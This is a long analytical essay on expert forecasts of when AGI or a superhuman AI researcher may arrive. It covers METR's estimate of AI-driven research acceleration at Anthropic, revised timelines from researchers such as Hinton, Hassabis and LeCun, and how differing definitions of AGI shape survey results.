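Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their estimates earlier again in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They relied mainly on "time horizons" measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Based on new models, they shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four or four and a half.

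Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. A threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new pace. So perhaps a third of his eighteen-month revision came from his judgement about what coding requires rather than from the trend.

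By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had a method they liked better. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they estimate how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolate the extra speed, meaning the speed-up minus one. Kokotajlo thought that AI was doubling programmers' speed (an extra speed of 1), that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up (an extra speed of 19). Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. His overall forecast was half a year earlier.

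Lifland was very uncertain, giving an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third author, had a 50% date of January 2029. All three were forecasting what would happen if companies went as fast as they technically could.

### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

METR then measured something close to the acceleration that the January model had given little weight to, and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

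The main estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3.

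That caution was sensible, because other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). According to Bot Mutiny, METR thought the figure might have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

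METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. This guess has influenced timelines more than the doubling itself, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also found nothing obvious that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

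### How a doubling became a forecast for 2027

Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the result was much more important than it might sound. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that doubling the pace of progress requires AI to make researchers far more than twice as fast.

Progress comes from using more training compute and from finding better algorithms. Suppose each normally supplies half. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

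0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Finding better algorithms in turn takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra used a simple model that weights the two equally, with the pace of discovery proportional to the square root of their product. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, she got a range of four to nine times, then raised her estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff had informally reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

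If AI makes researchers ten times faster and is still improving, they should make the next improvements sooner. Cotra thought that a naive extrapolation from this implied superintelligence within a year. Her 2020 model had put much less capable AI three decades away.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, went back over the numbers and took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would be. This is roughly the normal pace of 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The speed-up also came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*.

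They now forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

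| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's judgement about which research is worth doing | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up from each extra point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
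| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods assume that automation does not accelerate progress any further, so their dates might be too late. Their close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods rely heavily on information from Anthropic, whether through METR's estimate, employees' reports or the company's own records. If Anthropic's position is unusual or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

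Others shortened their estimates too. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had come to expect superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. The trade press soon covered the change. According to the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), experts thought superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The headline included no probability, and its wording is compatible with a chance as low as 5%.

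### Tadepalli's reply

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely accepted METR's findings and showed how AI's help could account for the acceleration, but within weeks he was uncomfortable with it. He makes several objections in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), and the one about experiments seems the strongest.

METR had ruled out training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli thinks experiment compute probably grew faster than before, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. Experiment compute at twice its trend level could make overall progress about 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

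In Cotra's simple model, tripling the pace of discovery requires the product of labour and experiment compute to rise to nine times its usual level. If experiment compute has doubled, labour needs to rise to only 4.5 times its usual level. That is still a large speed-up, but less than half of what Anthropic's staff reported.

He also distrusts those reports because they came from informal polls on Slack. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up the best AI models, and he suspects the researchers would disagree. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to keep using the best models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to working only about 1.3 times as fast.

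GPT-5.2 was already a useful model, so his 1.3 leaves out whatever help it gave. But OpenAI released it in December 2025, shortly after METR's baseline period ended, so it is a fair baseline for judging later change. The more serious problem is that these researchers work at a different company. If Anthropic's staff gain no more than OpenAI's, then even with twice the usual experiment compute, Cotra's model gives overall progress of about 1.3 times the old pace. That is at the bottom of the range METR would not have found surprising, and close to the 1.4 it got with other companies' models included. Someone who accepts Tadepalli's figures should therefore conclude either that Anthropic's progress hasn't doubled or that it has roughly doubled for some further reason.

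His other main objection would hold even if METR's findings were exactly right. METR studied progress towards automating AI research, but people with long timelines often expect the delay to come later, when AI has to learn work that it can't practise on a computer or for which data is scarce. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

He also points out that Google DeepMind had caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks, although its reports on automating research looked more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. Catching up should have been difficult if better internal models gave a company a decisive lead. But he admits that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

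### Erdil, Narayanan and Kapoor

Ege Erdil, one of the critics who had called Yudkowsky and Soares's claims unfalsifiable, now works at Google DeepMind and sees a 50% chance of full automation by 2040. He debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagreed mainly over whether better AI can keep accelerating AI research when the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Erdil gave such runaway acceleration a 10–20% chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

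Both men agreed that the world needed a plan. Erdil expected that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. His date of 2040 would have counted as early in most of the books of 2014–2020.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a world-changing technology like electricity or the internet, rather than as a separate species. They expect its largest economic effects to take decades, because companies and professions have to reorganize around a new technology before they gain much from it. Factory owners needed about forty years to do so with electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for AGI and doubt that reaching it would mark a sudden change.

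METR's estimate doesn't directly test their view, because an AI company that uses its own models to write its own software has few of the rules, old habits and safety worries that slow down a hospital. They could accept that Anthropic's research has doubled in speed and still expect the rest of the economy to take decades. The estimate would count against their view if AI researchers soon produced systems that can do a job without any reorganization around them. Kokotajlo expects this to happen soon, while Erdil thinks it will probably take longer.

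### Two decades apart

The gap between LEAP's 2050 and these much earlier dates already existed when the panel answered, six months before METR's report, so timing alone doesn't explain it. In April 2026, while LEAP was preparing to ask its members, Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in 2028. Wladawsky-Berger wrote in 2025 that leaders of AI companies were predicting human-level AI for 2026–2029 and that the panel expected it to take longer. The panel would probably give an earlier date if asked again.

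Some of the gap exists because the forecasts answered different questions. A superhuman AI researcher could exist before AI can replace good lawyers and accountants, and AI 2027 excluded deliberate slowdowns, which LEAP's members had to allow for. These differences can't explain the whole gap, because AI 2027 also gave a 35–65% chance of AI that automates all white-collar work before 2028.

People inside the companies also experience AI differently from the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said that it cut the time for a suitable task by at least three quarters. Over half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI would be capable of four fifths or more of what they do now, but only 5% of American workers thought so about their own jobs. The staff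 see new models before anyone else and use them for coding, which AI is unusually good at. That helps them forecast the automation of AI research but may mislead them about nursing or law. They also chose to work at an AI company and have a financial interest in its success.

Experts still disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Most considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent to the 2023 survey gave only a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Anyone who accepts that estimate has little reason to expect AI to accelerate its own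 development before then.

Two forecasters who disagree only about how likely this feedback loop is can have 50% dates decades apart. Suppose both think that a runaway acceleration would bring AGI before 2030, and that otherwise AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2030 to 2080. One gives the acceleration a 55% chance, so her 50% date falls before 2030. The other gives it 20%, so his probability of AGI rises by 1.6 percentage points a year from 2030 and reaches 50% in about 2049. Erdil and Kokotajlo could therefore reasonably agree that their probabilities weren't hugely different, even though a reader who saw only their dates would think they disagreed about almost everything.

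## What the same authors and researchers said later

The Metaculus forecast may have shortened partly because newcomers with shorter timelines joined. Comparing each person's earlier and later estimates avoids that problem, though several people changed the event they were predicting as well as the date. The table compares what five of the authors and seven of Ford's interviewees said in 2014–2020 with what they said later.

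| Person | 2014–2020 | Later | Event in the later statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Sizeable chance by mid-century (2014) | On track, no date (2025) | AGI |
| Max Tegmark | 2045, from a poll (2017) | Other people's shorter forecasts (2023) | AGI |
| Stuart Russell | About 2099 (2019) | Possible by the end of the 2030s (2024) | AI that outperforms people in many critical areas |
| Toby Ord | Even chance by about 2120 (2020) | Could easily be after 2036 (2026) | AGI |
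| Robin Hanson | Two to four centuries (2016) | None listed | – |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2028–2118 (2018) | 2030–2045 (2025) | AGI |
| Yoshua Bengio | Refused to guess (2018) | A few years to a couple of decades (2023) | Human-level AI |
| Demis Hassabis | No year (2018) | Late 2028 to late 2029 (2026) | AI with every human cognitive ability |
| Yann LeCun | 2068–2118 (2018) | About 2034, possibly much later (2024) | Human-level AI |
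| Gary Marcus | Very unlikely by 2029 (2019) | Offered to bet against 2029 (2022) | Three of five set tasks |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2029 (2018) | 2029 (2024) | AGI |
| Rodney Brooks | 2200 (2018) | No new year (2025) | Human-like dexterity |

Several people in the table later moved their estimates earlier by decades, and nobody clearly moved to a later date. The pattern may look stronger than it is, because journalists have more reason to interview famous researchers who have changed their minds than ones who haven't.

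### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Hinton publicly revised his estimate over about two months. In March 2023 he told CBS News that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. On 1 May, in the *New York Times* article that announced his departure from Google, he remembered his old estimate as 30 to 50 years or even longer. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

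In 2018 he had given Ford a range of 2028 to 2118 for a machine passing a two-hour Turing test. His 2023 estimate of five to twenty years means 2028 to 2043, so the earliest date stayed the same and the latest moved 75 years closer. He also took the early dates more seriously than he had with Ford. The 2023 estimate was for a harder milestone, since a machine could pass for human in conversation without being smarter than people in general.

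Hinton's main reason was that he had changed his mind about the brain, which he had long believed was better than machines. According to the Chinese blogger 立平坐看云起 in *他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者* (2026), by early 2023 he thought that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and merely smaller. In an interview with *MIT Technology Review* that May, he pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and large language models had a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He concluded that the models might have a better way of learning than we do.

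He also thought machines had a large advantage in sharing what they learn. Thousands of identical copies of a neural network can each study different data and then pool the changes to their connections, so every copy knows what the others learned. People have to explain things to each other in sentences, which is very slow. Finally, the models could explain why a joke was funny, which he had regarded as a sign of real understanding.

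The argument about sharing seems stronger than the one about connections. GPT-4 had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so some of its knowledge came from the amount of text rather than from a better way of learning. Hinton answered this sort of objection by saying that a trained model can pick up a new task from very few examples. Both arguments suggest that machines could overtake people without another great discovery, but neither shows how long that would take, and "5 to 20" years was Hinton's guess.

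In August 2025, Hinton told CNN that he still expected it in 5 to 20 years. That meant 2030 to 2045, two years later than the same estimate had meant in 2023. In mid-2026 he predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence within his lifetime, as TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports from a conference in New York. Because he was 78, this prediction suggests the earlier part of his range.

More recently, in October, Hinton thought governments might have only one or two years left to prepare regulation and safety testing, according to 虎嗅網's *AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026). That deadline for preparation could pass long before AGI arrives. In November he lectured in Toronto alongside Paul Christiano, under a headline about a "three-year alarm bell". The three years came from Christiano, who saw a high risk of an AI takeover within that time. Hinton conceded that superintelligence was closer than he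 had ever believed, but Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports no date from him.

Bengio, who had earlier refused to guess, gave a range in July 2023. He told a US Senate subcommittee that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could be a few years or a couple of decades away. That spring he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He said he probably wouldn't have signed it a year earlier, but progress had sped up unexpectedly and machines could now converse well enough to pass for human.

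Bengio had described AI progress to Ford as hills behind hills. Someone who reaches the top of one hill early still can't tell how many are left, so he could have kept refusing to guess, but the early arrival is some evidence about how long a hill takes. He still thought machines were weak at slow, deliberate reasoning, but he no longer felt able to assume that fixing this would take decades. His new range is so wide that it mainly rules out very long timelines, and he stressed the short end because a world with only five years to prepare would be in the most trouble.

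Bengio, Hinton, Russell and many colleagues expressed a similar view in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*. They wrote that people must take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform humans across many critical domains "within this decade or the next". For Russell this is more a change of emphasis than a contradiction, because his estimate of eighty years had always allowed for an overnight breakthrough, and a possibility can be worth taking seriously at a probability of 10%. Still, by 2024 he was willing to put his name to a date some sixty years earlier than the one in *Human Compatible*.

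In September 2026, *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported a further warning by Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. If they are right, estimates based on how fast humans have made progress would put AGI too late.

### Hassabis's two to three years

Hassabis told Ford in 2018 that DeepMind was a long way from its remaining milestones. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2023), he expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years", which could describe something well short of AGI. For a long time afterwards, his usual estimate for AGI itself was five to ten years. He shortened it several times in 2026, most recently in an October interview with *The Wall Street Journal*. "It's soon," he told the newspaper, as quoted in Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*. "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

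The Shanghai news outlet behind 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) traces the changes over the year:

| Interview | Estimate | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By April 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | June 2029 to June 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

Between June and October, the near end of his range moved eight months earlier and the far end twenty months earlier, a smaller change than "from five years to two" suggests. With the extra year he allowed on either side in June, his range ran from mid-2028 to mid-2032, which already included the entire October range. Kanchwala notes that other outlets report longer estimates from early 2026, so it is uncertain how his estimate changed before April.

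It is also unclear how far Hassabis's estimate has moved since 2018. He has said that he and his co-founders thought of DeepMind as a twenty-year project when they started it in 2010. If he privately held to that plan when he spoke to Ford, he already expected AGI around 2030, and his latest estimate is only a year or two earlier.

Hassabis doesn't seem to have lowered his bar for AGI. He defines it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. In Kanchwala's version, developers would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, instead describes a cutoff of 1901 and the discoveries Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Either test is much harder than doing most jobs as well as a typical person,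 because very few people could pass it.

Reports of the October interview barely explain why he now expects AGI sooner. 澎湃新闻 suggests that one reason was progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs. Isomorphic reported in February that its software was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, an earlier program, at predicting how a drug molecule fits a protein in the hardest cases. That result is impressive but is weak evidence about how soon a machine will have every human ability.

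Progress on the gaps Hassabis had named himself would be a better guide. Early in 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that getting AI to learn continuously "has not been cracked yet". He also wanted better memory and more efficient use of the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. In April he called computing power the biggest bottleneck. Outsiders would have good reason to follow him if his researchers had solved one of these problems by October, but the reports don't mention a solution.

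Hassabis has an interest in predicting an early date for AGI, because it helps to justify spending on the computing power needed to create it. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* describes AGI as his life's goal and notes that only a few companies, including Google, have that much computing power. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reports that he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 and became chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. The Greek news report Enikos' *Google* (2026) describes the new post as devoted entirely to AGI. But he had much the same interest in 2018, so it can't easily explain the change in his estimate. He also sees unreleased models, which gives him better information than most forecasters.

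### What LeCun, Marcus and Brooks think is missing

LeCun cut his estimate by at least forty years. He had told Ford that AGI might take 50 or 100 years, but in October 2024 he wrote on X that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and that it could take much longer because things in AI almost always do. Few people noticed the change, as he sounded sceptical in reply to people who expected AGI within a year or two. Yet even a full decade would put human-level AI in 2034, earlier than 17 of the 18 guesses in Ford's poll.

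LeCun's list of the abilities AI lacks has hardly changed. He thinks large language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan. He wants systems with a "world model" that would let them predict the consequences of an action before taking it, and he thinks they must learn this model largely from video or other sensory data.

He supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

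16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10^14 bytes

A small child has already seen about as much data as there is in the text used to train a large language model, and that text would take a person more than a hundred thousand years to read. LeCun concludes from this that text alone will never be enough. The calculation shows that video is a huge source of data, but not that AI needs it. Most of what a child sees is repetitive, and people who are born blind grow up with normal intelligence. LeCun replies that repetition is useful because a system can learn only from data that has some structure to discover.

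Hassabis disagrees with LeCun about how much has to change. Stellar Moments' interview summary *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) quotes him rejecting LeCun's view of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models: "Transformers aren't dead ends, that's clearly wrong". Both men want AI to have better memory and expect further research to matter. But AGI in two or three years is at least imaginable if engineers can add the missing abilities to existing models, while starting afresh would probably take longer. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that develops world models, so he too has a commercial interest in being right.

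Marcus turned his doubts about 2029 into a bet. In May 2022, after Elon Musk said that he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by then, Marcus offered him $100,000 at even odds. Marcus named five things that he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
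- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would have won Marcus's bet if AI could do at least three of the listed tasks, but he didn't accept it. The list made the claim in *Rebooting AI* much easier to test. It also defined AGI in a fairly unusual way, since Musk could have won even if AI never learned to cook. Marcus's reason for doubt was the same as in 2019, the lack of an explicit model of the world, which he also blames for language models making things up. This is an argument against relying on language models alone. If developers combine them with symbolic methods, it is no particular reason to expect AGI in 2060 rather than 2032.

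Brooks emphasized the body most. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, he criticized companies that hoped to teach robots to use their hands with videos of people at work. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors of the most sensitive kinds, and video records none of what they detect. Brooks described an experiment in which a woman took about seven seconds to pick up a match and light it. After the experimenters numbed her fingertips, she took almost four times as long, although she could see as well as before.

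Brooks expects the same difficulty to hold robots back until engineers find ways to collect and use touch data. This is a good reason to doubt early dates for the 2016 survey's HLMI, which has to do every task, including physical ones. It matters much less for Hassabis's AGI, which only has to match human mental abilities. Brooks could be right that skilled robot hands are a long way off even if Hassabis is right about 2029. Brooks reviews his dated predictions every January, but he meant the 2018 predictions to stay fixed, so they don't show how he would answer Ford's question today.

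### Kurzweil keeps 2029

Of the guesses Ford published with names attached, only Kurzweil's came to look ordinary without his changing it. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he again predicted human-level AI by 2029, and his main reason was still the steady growth in how much computing a dollar buys. He argued that language models had three important weaknesses left, in contextual memory, common sense and social interaction, and that more computing power and better algorithms would fix them.

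Kurzweil kept the date of 2029 but came to expect more by then. His original forecast and the bet he made in 2002 concerned a Turing test. In a 2024 interview with *The Guardian*, he said that AGI would arrive at the same time, and described it as AI that can do everything any human can do, but better. He added that AI might need a few years beyond 2029 to surpass the best people at a few things, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. His job at Google, where he has worked since 2012, can't be the reason for the date, because he published it in 1999. His reputation is a more likely source of bias, because he has defended that year for a quarter of a century.

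### The authors who avoided dates

Bostrom has become more impressed by the pace of AI but has not named a year for AGI. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) summarizes a 2025 interview with *The London Standard* in which he said, "It's all happening now," and that the world seemed to be on the track towards AGI. In 2014 he had thought that the expert surveys put too little probability on very late dates. These views are consistent, since someone with a broad distribution should move probability towards early dates when progress is fast. But he gave no probabilities either time, so we can't tell how much his estimate changed. He also said that civilization might destroy itself before it could try superintelligence, a possibility that he and Müller had told their survey respondents to set aside.

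Tegmark continued to rely on other people's forecasts. In *Life 3.0* he cited the poll of AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference, and in a 2023 TED talk he cited the fall in forecasters' estimates on Metaculus and predictions by the leaders of AI companies. Some of the difference between his two sets of dates therefore comes from the change in sources.

Ord's position has changed less than most. His estimate of an even chance of AGI within a century allowed for a wide range of dates, and in 2026 he was still saying that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. That would have been unremarkable in 2020, but by 2026 it put him among the more cautious forecasters, mainly because so many others had moved to earlier dates.

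Hanson may no longer expect ordinary AI to take two to four centuries, even though he has no entry here. The conditions he set in 2019 for trusting past progress no longer hold, because the field's tools and incentives have changed a great deal. He could therefore give a much earlier date without abandoning his method.

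## How the meaning of AGI shifted between forecasts

Someone who predicted in 2013 that AGI would arrive by 2040 and someone who predicts it today may have different machines in mind. Some forecasters require skilled robots, while others consider only office work. Some set a limit on cost, and a few ask only when AI will take over one kind of job. These differences can make opinion seem to have changed when only the event being forecast has changed, and they can also hide a real change in opinion.

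### What each forecast counts

| Event | What AI has to do | Physical work | Cost limit | Human standard | Feasible or in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2012–13 | Most professions | Partly | None | A typical human | Has to exist |
| HLMI, from 2016 | Every task | Yes | Cheaper than people | Better than human workers | Feasible |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Yes | Cheaper than people | Better than human workers | Feasible |
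| Ford's human-level AI, 2018 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Has to exist |
| Metaculus AGI | Pass four tests | Yes | None | Varies by test | Has to exist |
| LEAP AGI, 2026 | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | Five times the cost of human labour | Better than nine in ten professionals | On sale |
| Automated coder, 2026 | One company's programming | No | Only indirectly | The company's engineers | Available to one company |
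| Superhuman AI researcher, 2026 | One company's AI research | No | Only indirectly | The best researchers | Available to one company |

These definitions cannot be ranked from easiest to hardest to meet. An expensive robot of average ability could meet the 2012–13 definition of HLMI without coming near LEAP's definition of AGI. Software that excels at office work but cannot do physical work could meet LEAP's definition without coming near the HLMI one.

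Metaculus requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. 80,000 Hours objects to the robotics requirement and to the lack of any test that involves a long project or an original scientific idea. A model could therefore meet most of the conditions easily and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

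LEAP has two versions of its AGI definition. In the main text of its post, the Forecasting Research Institute sets the bar at the 90th percentile of professionals, judged by their performance in 2025. A footnote describes AGI as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work. The second version is harder to meet in fields where the best person is far better than someone at the 90th percentile. The first is the better one to cite with the panel's date of 2050 because it has the detailed criteria.

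### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the clearest measure of how much wording matters. The researchers' combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but in 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey assigned the two questions at random, so the 1,714 people who dated HLMI shouldn't have been more optimistic about AI than the 774 who dated full automation.

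The raw answers show the same gap, so the fitted curves didn't create it. Adamczewski gives these medians:

| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

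About 85% of the people who gave a date for a 50% chance of AI doing all tasks put it within 50 years. The median for all occupations was 70 years. The gap between the combined dates for tasks and occupations was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, so it was not limited to one survey.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they list several possibilities. One is that they told only the respondents dating HLMI to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the others may have been allowing for a war or an economic collapse. But the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. Disruption alone could explain that gap only if respondents thought it about 93% likely (1 − 2/30), and few researchers can have been that sure of it.

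Another possibility is that people estimated when AI would be adopted when they read about occupations, although both questions said "Think feasibility, not adoption". This is an easy mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review written for decision-makers, says that the full automation of labour requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". Many researchers also have good reasons to expect slow adoption. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But factories took about forty years to reorganize around electric motors, while the gap in the survey is 69 years. Adoption probably explains some of the gap, but it would have to be extraordinarily slow to explain all of it.

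Grace and colleagues also wonder whether "occupations" makes people think of physical work while "tasks" does not. Other answers in the survey count against this. Before dating full automation, respondents named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to go. Jobs in computing and mathematics came up most often, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39). Building and repair work didn't make the top five. (The respondents were AI researchers, so many of them had picked something close to their own job.)

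The request to name a last occupation may be the best explanation. Suppose a researcher expects machines to master 99 of every 100 occupations by 2050 and the last one by 2120. She should answer 2120 to both questions. But if nobody has asked her to think of the hardest case, she may read "every task" as "practically everything" and say 2050. The later date would then be the better answer to the question as written, but most readers want to know the earlier one. The team could test this by asking half of the people who date HLMI to name the hardest task first.

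Few people seem to have believed in 2116 itself. Adamczewski found that opinion on occupations was split. When people were asked, in effect, whether full automation would happen by 2080 or 2100, one large group was almost certain that it would and another was almost certain that it would not.

### When would Bostrom agree?

A forecasting tournament in 2022 tried to avoid the problem of definition by handing it to one person. The organizers asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The forecasters spent four months on this and other questions, working in teams and competing for prizes for well-argued answers. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the medians:

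| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The samples were small. About 30 superforecasters answered, and at most 15 experts, of whom five worked on AI.

Using Bostrom as the judge has two advantages. He can say yes or no in borderline cases, such as whether a robot that sometimes burns dinner counts as able to cook, so nobody else has to settle them. He can also consider evidence that nobody foresaw in 2022, which a fixed list of tests would omit.

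But forecasters then have to predict Bostrom as well as the technology. He might affirm AGI early because he worries about its risks, or late because he is careful with concepts, and he could change his standard over time. He was born in 1973, so a question that runs to 2100 also needs a rule for what happens after his death. Even if he gave a clear "yes", a government couldn't tell from it whether AI could do a nurse's job. In 2025 he said that the world seemed to be on track towards AGI, which suggests he didn't think it had arrived.

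The same forecasters gave very different answers when the organizers described the event in other ways:

| Event | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system passes four tests | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as much | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| World output grows by more than 15% in a year | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

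Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' answers for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2070. That is about three times their 13% estimate for AI that could fully replace human labour. Some of the difference may come from the setting, because the 13% is from a survey held after the tournament, without teamwork or prizes. The superforecasters also answered that survey inconsistently. About 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072.

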